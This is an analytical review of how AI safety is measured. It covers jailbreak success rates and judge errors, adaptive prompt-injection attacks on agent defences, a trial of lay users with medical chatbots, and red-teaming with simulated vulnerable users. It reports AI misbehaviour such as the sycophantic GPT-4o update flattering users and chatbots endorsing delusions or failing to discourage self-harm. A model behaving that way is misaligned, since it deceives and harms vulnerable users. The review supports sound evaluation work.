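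False alarms distort results most when an attacker gets many tries and a single flagged answer counts as success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored millions of answers from a small Qwen model and audited the 20 prompts that were hardest to jailbreak. Almost all the apparent successes on these prompts were false, and they made up about 1.4 per cent of the answers. If false alarms occur independently at that rate, a prompt that never truly succeeds has a 76 per cent chance of at least one false success in 100 tries.

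Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of their 50 requests, without using a jailbreak. With one answer per request, every judge had reported zero success. With 100, the keyword judge reported 100 per cent and the Qwen3 judge 50 per cent. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. Repetition may well have exposed real failures, but these figures can't show how many. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends counting a request as a success only after collecting several flagged answers to it. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that relies on thousands of random variations had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

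### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures still leaves a range of possible failure rates. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup>

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to programs that learn to control machines. It calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

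If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. Across ten million conversations, that allows up to about 10,000 failures, though the true number could be lower, even zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when sampling turns up no harmful answers, the lower bound is zero and so gives no information about how rare they are. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in ten million, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

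The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge missed 16.4 per cent of failures, as the MLCommons judge did on the human-labelled answers, the bound would rise from 0.1 to about 0.12 per cent.

Dependence between trials matters far more. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts sent 100 times each. If a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repetitions add no information about other prompts, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts is about 9.5 per cent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so 3,000 steps from a few long tasks are not 3,000 independent trials either.

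Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies only to the kinds of input that the testers used. An attacker looks for inputs that the test left out and reuses those that work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that new attacks often break most easily the very defences that had stopped almost every attack in public benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for agents and found that some with low attack success rates against fixed attacks had rates of up to 50 per cent once the attacker could revise its injections. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so 50 per cent isn't an estimate for all tasks, but it does show that the earlier low rates did not limit what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

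Ordinary users can break the assumption without trying to. A medical chatbot's testers, for example, might always describe their symptoms fully. If 2 per cent of real users leave out an important symptom, and a quarter of those get dangerously wrong advice, then 0.5 per cent of conversations fail. That is 50,000 in ten million, five times the supposed upper bound, and the testers would see none of these failures in 3,000 trials or any larger number. The success criterion may also exclude such failures. MLCommons leaves medical advice out of its jailbreak benchmark, and its standard accepts a full answer to a medical question as long as it carries a disclaimer.

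Forecasting can help testers estimate the risk of rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful output, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the researchers added queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones and that attackers don't adapt. It also relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can shift the forecast.

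### Where the rates are still useful

Success rates are still useful, and they work best as regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to check whether anything has got worse. The developer keeps the requests, settings, number of tries and judge the same, and changes only the model. If the judge's error rates also stay the same, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With the judge from the earlier example, a fall in the true failure rate from 10 to 2 per cent would appear as a fall from 13.5 to 6.7 per cent. Both reported figures are too high, but the reported fall of 6.8 percentage points is close to the true fall of 8.

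This argument has limits. An update that replaces short refusals with longer, helpful but safe answers may cause more false alarms, making the model seem worse. The developer should therefore have people label some answers from both versions. Resisting a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones, as the replayed contest attacks showed, so a regression test is more useful for detecting that a defence has been lost than for proving that it is strong.

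MLCommons uses a similar argument to compare systems. Maple and colleagues grade each system against a fixed reference system, using the same judge and hoping that shared errors will largely cancel out, though they acknowledge that errors may vary between systems. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or produced answers that the judge could not decode, and the data don't show which. The grades are reasonable as a first sorting, but small differences between systems mean little.

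Some red teaming doesn't need an attack success rate. If a tester can reproduce a conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice, developers can start work on the failure before anyone knows how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticism. The rate matters when someone claims that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked.

### What a report must disclose

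A reader needs enough detail to tell which probability a reported rate estimates and how accurate the estimate is. Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues make overlapping recommendations, and together with the calculations above they suggest that a report should give:

- the success criterion, with examples of borderline answers;
- the number of requests, where they came from and whose behaviour they are supposed to represent;
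- the attacker's access, budget and instructions (which can change the results by themselves), and whether it could adapt to the target;
- the model's version, system instructions, temperature and other settings;
- the number of answers drawn for each request, the rule for stopping and the rule for combining them into one result;
- the rate for a single try, and the rate for the plain request with as many tries as the attack had;
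- the judge's misses and false alarms against human labels, from clinicians if the answers are medical, with separate figures for each model and attack;
- a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge.

The number of requests is often small, which makes the reported rate imprecise. With 50 independent requests and a reported rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, before any allowance for the judge's errors. If the test found no failures, the report should give an upper bound on the failure rate, not just zero. Similarly, when Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, find no jailbreak that works reliably across a whole area of misuse, they report the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one by the same method.

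Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Authors can rarely fix this later unless they kept detailed records. If a team saves every prompt, answer and verdict, others can recount the results with a different judge or number of tries.

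## Why people get worse answers than the model gives alone

An attack success rate measures what a model writes but doesn't measure what the reader does next, and the harm from medical advice depends on both. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a randomised trial that measured both. People who consulted a chatbot were much worse at naming what might be wrong than the chatbot was by itself. They were also worse than people who used a search engine or relied on what they already knew.

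### The design of the trial

The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited them online to match the national population and paid them £2.25 each. Participants read a scenario and played the patient, and most did this twice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario included details of the patient's life and medical history that were irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

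They then answered two questions. The first asked which health service they needed, with five options from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the best option for each scenario. The second asked for every medical condition relevant to that choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one of the conditions that four other doctors had listed as plausible.

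The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), for as long as they liked and without knowing which model it was. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

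Working alone, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right service in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group did. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing where to seek care, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

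In a plain-language summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off not using chatbots. The results support this for working out what might be wrong. But people did equally well with and without chatbots at deciding where to go for care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the problem. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

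### Where the right answer goes missing

The researchers also searched the conversations for the conditions that each model mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right service, given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

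For GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by 29 points when a participant, rather than the doctors, described the case. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. For Command R+, the first drop was about 18 points and the second at least 39. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, though with margins of error of about 6 points, the order in conversation could be due to chance.

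To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it.

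The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model wrote mainly about a single term that wasn't central to the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one, "pre-eclampsia" in the other). In two others, it began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In one conversation, the model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

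Even when the model mentioned the right condition, it usually mentioned others too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Someone who keeps 1.33 out of 2.21 suggestions at random will drop any particular one 40 per cent of the time. By this rough calculation, near-random choice would explain most of the second loss.

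Participants had little basis for their choices. Two seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But participants could sometimes correct the model. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, and the participant steered the conversation back to the right conclusion.

### Two people with the same headache

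Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistency, which is only partly fair. A sudden start is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding, so the first participant left out a crucial fact, and mentioning it should affect the answer. A doctor who heard the first description would have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o recommended rest without knowing. It also gave too little weight to the symptoms in that message, which were already alarming. Meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, can cause all three.

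### Why exam scores did not predict the result

Developers often demonstrate a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models mostly passed (the pass mark is about 60 per cent). In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent but participants who used it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Across scenarios, the scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results. This is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage). Simulated users did not predict the participants' results either.

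An exam question removes the steps at which participants failed. Someone with medical training has already chosen the symptoms to include, among them the decisive ones, and the possible answers are listed. The score depends only on which letter the model picks, so it doesn't measure whether a frightened person could have found the right answer among three suggestions.

The same thing happens outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers use a chatbot to answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The workers could see the whole question and earned a bonus for each correct answer. When the model was tested alone in the standard format, replying with a single letter, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer in its own words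 cut the difference to 10 points.

The benchmark also exaggerated the gap between models. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when each model answered alone and in its own words. With users, its lead was 9 points, or 5 if the users had first tried the question by themselves. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, partly because their questions were less clearly worded than the benchmark's. Users of the weaker model sometimes caught its mistakes, which partly made up for its weakness. A company choosing between the two models on benchmark scores would expect a much bigger improvement than its customers would get.

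### Why a search for bad outputs would miss it

An interaction failure is a bad outcome that occurs when a person and a model work together but not when either works alone. The results on naming conditions fit this definition well, since the models did far better by themselves and people did better without them. The results on choosing a service fit less well, since the models alone chose wrongly 44 per cent of the time and a good part of the failure was therefore in their advice.

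A judge that reads only the model's output would miss many cases where the participant failed to name a relevant condition. In at least a third of the conversations, the model mentioned one but the participant's final answer included none, so the judge would pass the model. In the gallstones conversation, the judge might see a reasonable reply to a vague complaint.

Testing outputs would still catch some of the problems in the trial. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a red-teaming study led by physicians, assessed 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to patients' questions. It classed between 5 and 13 per cent of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Reviewers like these would probably have objected to GPT-4o's advice to lie down in a dark room, but they could not have detected when a reader misunderstood or ignored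 a sound answer.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), three of the four models tested scored between 97 and 99 per cent on MedQA. But the older models already scored 94.9 per cent at naming conditions when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could have added only about 5 points, and a lack of it wasn't what limited participants. To improve participants' answers, newer models would have to be better at asking for missing facts and at making clear which suggestion matters most.

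A Chinese study of 6,360 people appears to be the closest to a repeat of the trial with later models. It is listed by Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials. The study compared the chatbot DeepSeek with search engines on 48 short cases and finished in July 2025. Participants answered once without help and again after using their assigned tool, which should show how much each tool changed their answers. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

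Tests without human users give mixed results. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, with 115,200 calls and concluded that a patient's style of language made no difference to the diagnosis. This suggests that misspelled or colloquial messages are no longer a serious obstacle. However, every call included the patient's complaint and a history of the illness, so the test shows little about users who leave things out. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) found that GPT-5 and four other models gave roughly three times as many wrong answers to the third question in real patients' conversations as to the first.

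Better models could help more with the choice of service, where the models' own advice was often wrong, but progress seems to have been slow. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study that gave 45 real cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT. Accuracy rose over the first versions but improved very little after GPT-4.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52 per cent of emergencies. When the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The 52 per cent figure calls for caution because it comes from only four cases, which the researchers repeated under different conditions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes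 measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the same four cases in several formats. Between 16.7 and 50 per cent of answers failed to send the patient to an emergency department, depending on the format. Across the wider set of cases, natural phrasing made models more likely to underestimate the urgency when the description was sparse, as many of the Oxford participants' descriptions were.

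### Playing the patient

Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that this removed the urgency and stress of real illness. It isn't obvious which way this biased the results. Someone in real pain has a stronger reason to keep asking and can press on the sore place when the chatbot asks where it hurts. But participants had all the symptoms in writing, while a real patient may not realise that last week's swollen calf has anything to do with today's breathlessness. Role-playing also can't easily explain why the chatbot groups did worse than the control group, which played the same parts for the same pay.

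In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) studied people with real symptoms. They offered a health chatbot through the Fitbit app, and 13,917 people described their symptoms to it. They randomly assigned participants to five versions, all built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

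The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the one that users led. An answer counted as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The two versions that used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a patient's history were right 77.5 per cent of the time. The two that chose their own questions were right 72.1 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. So people with real symptoms also leave out things a chatbot needs to know, and the chatbot can recover some of them by asking.

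The accuracy figures come from all or a sample of the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, so they may not hold for people who never saw a clinician. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. An interview addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial, but a user given five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously.

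Symptom-assessment apps, an older kind of program that typically asks set questions and then gives a recommendation, may help people decide where to seek care. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which laypeople made this decision. Their accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with a good app but did not change with a language model.

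### The model had the whole case

The models scored 94.9 per cent when they read a complete description written by doctors, which no patient writes, so the 60-point gap does not only reflect how badly people use chatbots. The scoring probably widened the gap too. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was right, so a model that listed five had more chances than a participant who listed one or two.

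The control group read the same scenarios and had their answers scored in the same way, so neither point affects the comparison with them. The incomplete description also doesn't explain the second loss, which happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The objection also applies to the benchmarks that developers cite. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that using benchmark scores to justify a medical chatbot assumes the chatbot can cope with a patient's first, incomplete messages, which the benchmarks never tested. The paper tests several models, with and without a short added instruction for handling first contact, on four scripted conversations that open with misspelled, harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger later. These conversations start the way a patient would, but four are too few to show how much such an instruction would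 help real users.

### When people and models do better together

Medical training seems to help people get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those who did not. These students knew which findings to report and could judge whether a suggestion made sense.

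Even doctors don't always benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with a language model and 74 per cent for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A more structured arrangement worked better in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the model's assessment came first and 82 per cent when it came second, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using their usual resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent, not significantly different from either pairing, so there was no sign that the clinicians improved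 on it.

The clearest case of people and models doing better together than either did alone involved no conversation between them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, merged physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models, using a formula that gave more weight to the more accurate sources. The merged lists were better than those of physicians alone or models alone, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model missed the correct diagnosis altogether, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. The physicians and models had all read the same complete case, and the formula chose among their diagnoses, whereas the Oxford participants had to choose for themselves.

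## How harm builds up over a conversation

Participants in the Oxford trial had a short conversation about a single case, and most failures resulted from a missing symptom or an overlooked suggestion. Some harms take longer to develop. A chatbot may do little damage by agreeing with a mistaken belief once, but a person who returns to the chatbot every day can become more certain of the belief each time it agrees.

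### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. A sycophantic model tries to please the user even when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

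The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, to the training reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

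OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good results everywhere else. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates before release, and block a release over a model's behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

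The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. The same kind of rating had also helped to train the model. Real people took part in the test, but OpenAI measured whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

### Why static tests might miss such harms

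Researchers who want to test whole conversations criticize static tests for three reasons. Static tests score answers one at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many answers that each look acceptable. They are designed around one typical user, although an answer that helps most people may harm a few. They also measure what the model writes, but the harm lies in changes to a person's beliefs, decisions or relationships.

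OpenAI's mistake is good evidence that outputs and short-term approval are the wrong things to measure, but it provides little evidence about the effects of conversation length or differences between users. The updated model flattered ordinary people in ordinary conversations, and a simple static test for sycophancy might well have caught it if OpenAI had had one. Researchers have to vary conversation length and the kind of user to find out whether they matter.

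### Red teaming with simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adapts red teaming to psychologically vulnerable users. In its system, SIM-VAIL, a language model plays the user and tries to steer the chatbot into a reply that would be bad for that person. The simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It also has one of six intents: to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, offer reassurance, become its main emotional support, play down symptoms, approve a risky action or glorify an extreme state of mind.

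The researchers tested nine chatbots with all 30 combinations, three times each, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted up to ten turns and ended early if the simulated user judged that it had found a failure. The instructions forbade direct requests for help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot couldn't pass just by refusing obvious requests. A judge model then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk.

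Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. One of their simulated users is depressed, has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and asks whether it is all right to take a break. "Yes" would be a kind and sensible answer for most tired people, but it makes this user's next cancellation easier, and the resulting isolation can deepen the depression and send the user back for more reassurance. Similarly, most people would enjoy a chatbot's interest in a strange coincidence, but someone who already suspects surveillance may take that interest as confirmation.

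A chatbot's replies can have a large combined effect even when each has a small one. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his colleagues are spying on him, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, so five of them raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, or from 10 to 78 per cent. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, he has learned nothing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a perfectly rational user is at risk from a sycophantic chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the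 truth.

Among simulated users with mental health conditions, the chatbots in SIM-VAIL behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They behaved better still with a psychologically healthy user who had the same six intents, so a test with one typical user would have missed much of the risk. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with simulated users modelled on real people's Reddit posts. Over 34 turns, delusion-related language increased if the original posters had often described such experiences, and stayed level or declined if they had not.

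The pattern doesn't fit the theory perfectly. Reassurance is a clear example of kindness that can keep OCD going, yet OCD scored lowest of the five vulnerabilities and reassurance scored lowest of the six intents. The chatbots may handle such requests well, or the judge may have been too lenient about reassurance.

Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3 and had the worst score of all nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, averaging 1.02 (the minimum is 1), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Claude models also played the user and the judge, which might have helped Claude's score. When GPT-5 played both roles instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test.

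### Does the risk grow from turn to turn?

Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply in those involving psychosis and mania. This seems to support testing whole conversations, but the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and may have pushed more as they went, so their later messages could have been harder to answer well.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these explanations. In about 500 conversations, they went back to the first reply that scored at least 7. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much safer. When they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, its later replies also improved, by roughly 0.4 points over the next five turns. So a bad reply makes later ones worse, perhaps partly by affecting what the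 simulated user writes next, but this effect was much smaller than that of the user's message.

### How doctors checked the judge

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of the exchanges, each one message and its reply, without knowing which chatbot had written the reply or how the judge had scored it. They mostly found the simulated users' messages plausible. Their ratings of the replies correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with one another's, where 1 means that two raters ranked the replies identically. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

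That is a fair reading of the two numbers, although they reflect how little the doctors agreed. If the doctors' disagreements were random errors, even a judge that always matched their consensus would have a correlation of only about √0.41, or 0.64, with a single doctor. By that rough standard, 0.49 is respectable. But the researchers adjusted for how severe each doctor was overall, so the figure can't show whether a 7 from the judge is as serious as a 7 from a doctor.

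The doctors may also have been the wrong people to ask. Only ten gave a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist; six were family doctors and one was an anaesthetist. They saw only one exchange at a time, so they could not check the central claim that harm builds up over many exchanges. A psychiatrist did rate 270 whole conversations, and his agreement with the judge was good, at 0.73, but he is the study's first author.

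The turn-by-turn scores call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them, including those for its own replies. In a separate check, models scored their own replies 0.9 points lower than other models did. This doesn't affect the ranking of chatbots, which comes from a different judge. The doctors' ratings also call for some caution because Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and employs one of the authors, paid for them. Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

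### The same distress with and without a delusion

SIM-VAIL's simulated users differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what causes a chatbot to fail. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, isolated the effect of delusional belief. They used 40 publicly reported cases to create 30 fictional people with delusions about a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI or a spiritual mission. A language model played two versions of each person, one with the delusion and one without. In both, the person's distress grew over 16 turns until it included thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Testing six chatbots with several sets of instructions produced 4,200 conversations.

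In conversations without a delusion, every chatbot's replies were almost always free of delusional content. When there was a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41 per cent and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent.

The delusion also affected whether the chatbots suggested getting help. In the last four turns, when the danger was greatest, the small model OLMo 3 7B suggested professional or other support at least once in 66 per cent of the conversations without a delusion and in 22 per cent of those with one. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were more likely to suggest help when there was a delusion.

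The weaker models detected the user's distress but still went along with the story. When the researchers asked them to assess the distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88 per cent of these final turns, with or without a delusion.

Aquilina and colleagues also separated sympathy from agreement. A chatbot can say that it must be frightening to feel watched without agreeing that anyone is watching. Repeated sympathy went with fewer suggestions of help, to the same extent with or without a delusion. Repeatedly accepting the user's premises went with fewer suggestions only when the premises were delusional (a correlation of −0.44, compared with +0.26 without a delusion). The researchers suspect that every premise a chatbot accepts makes it harder for the chatbot to change course later. This is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it, and how quickly distress grew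 made no detectable difference to the average outcome.

One set of instructions reduced the problem in the open models by telling them to check for delusional beliefs and then work out how to respond. But OLMo 3 7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of the non-delusional ones.

The judge in this study agreed with people more closely than SIM-VAIL's did, scoring between 0.72 and 0.82 on the safety questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The questions were narrower, such as whether a reply directed the user to support. The annotators had been trained on examples but were not clinical experts. Two had helped write the paper, and the other three were computer science students.

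### Replaying real conversations

When a language model simulates a troubled user, its messages may differ from what a real person would write. Some researchers have instead obtained chat logs from people who were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes the logs of 19 people, with about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The conversations averaged about 82 messages, but the median was 14.

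*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses how people and chatbots influenced each other in such logs. The person's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person lasted longer. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which the person introduces a delusion and the chatbot keeps it going.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 18 people to test newer models. The researchers selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They gave each model the passage up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. A judge scored the reply, and the researchers then discarded it and continued from the original conversation.

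| Chatbot | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

The first row exaggerates how much models have improved. Moore and colleagues chose passages for the first column because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion in them, and another answer from the same model will often be milder. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory of other conversations and its system instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. The 36.7 per cent from retesting GPT-4o is therefore a fairer starting point. GPT-5.4 still endorsed delusions far less often than that, but Gemini 3.1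 Flash-Lite endorsed them more often than its predecessor.

DelusionEval also provides the best evidence here that the length of a conversation matters. When GPT-5.4 could read only the selected passage of up to 20 messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of cases. When it could also read the 350 messages before the passage, it failed in 41.1 per cent. The researchers changed only how much of the earlier conversation the model could read, so the increase didn't come from a simulated user pushing harder. The comparison isn't perfect, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages. But in another analysis that allowed for the chatbot's earlier behaviour, every extra 100 messages still added about 4 percentage points to delusional behaviour and 6 to expressions of attachment to the user, though sycophancy did not clearly change.

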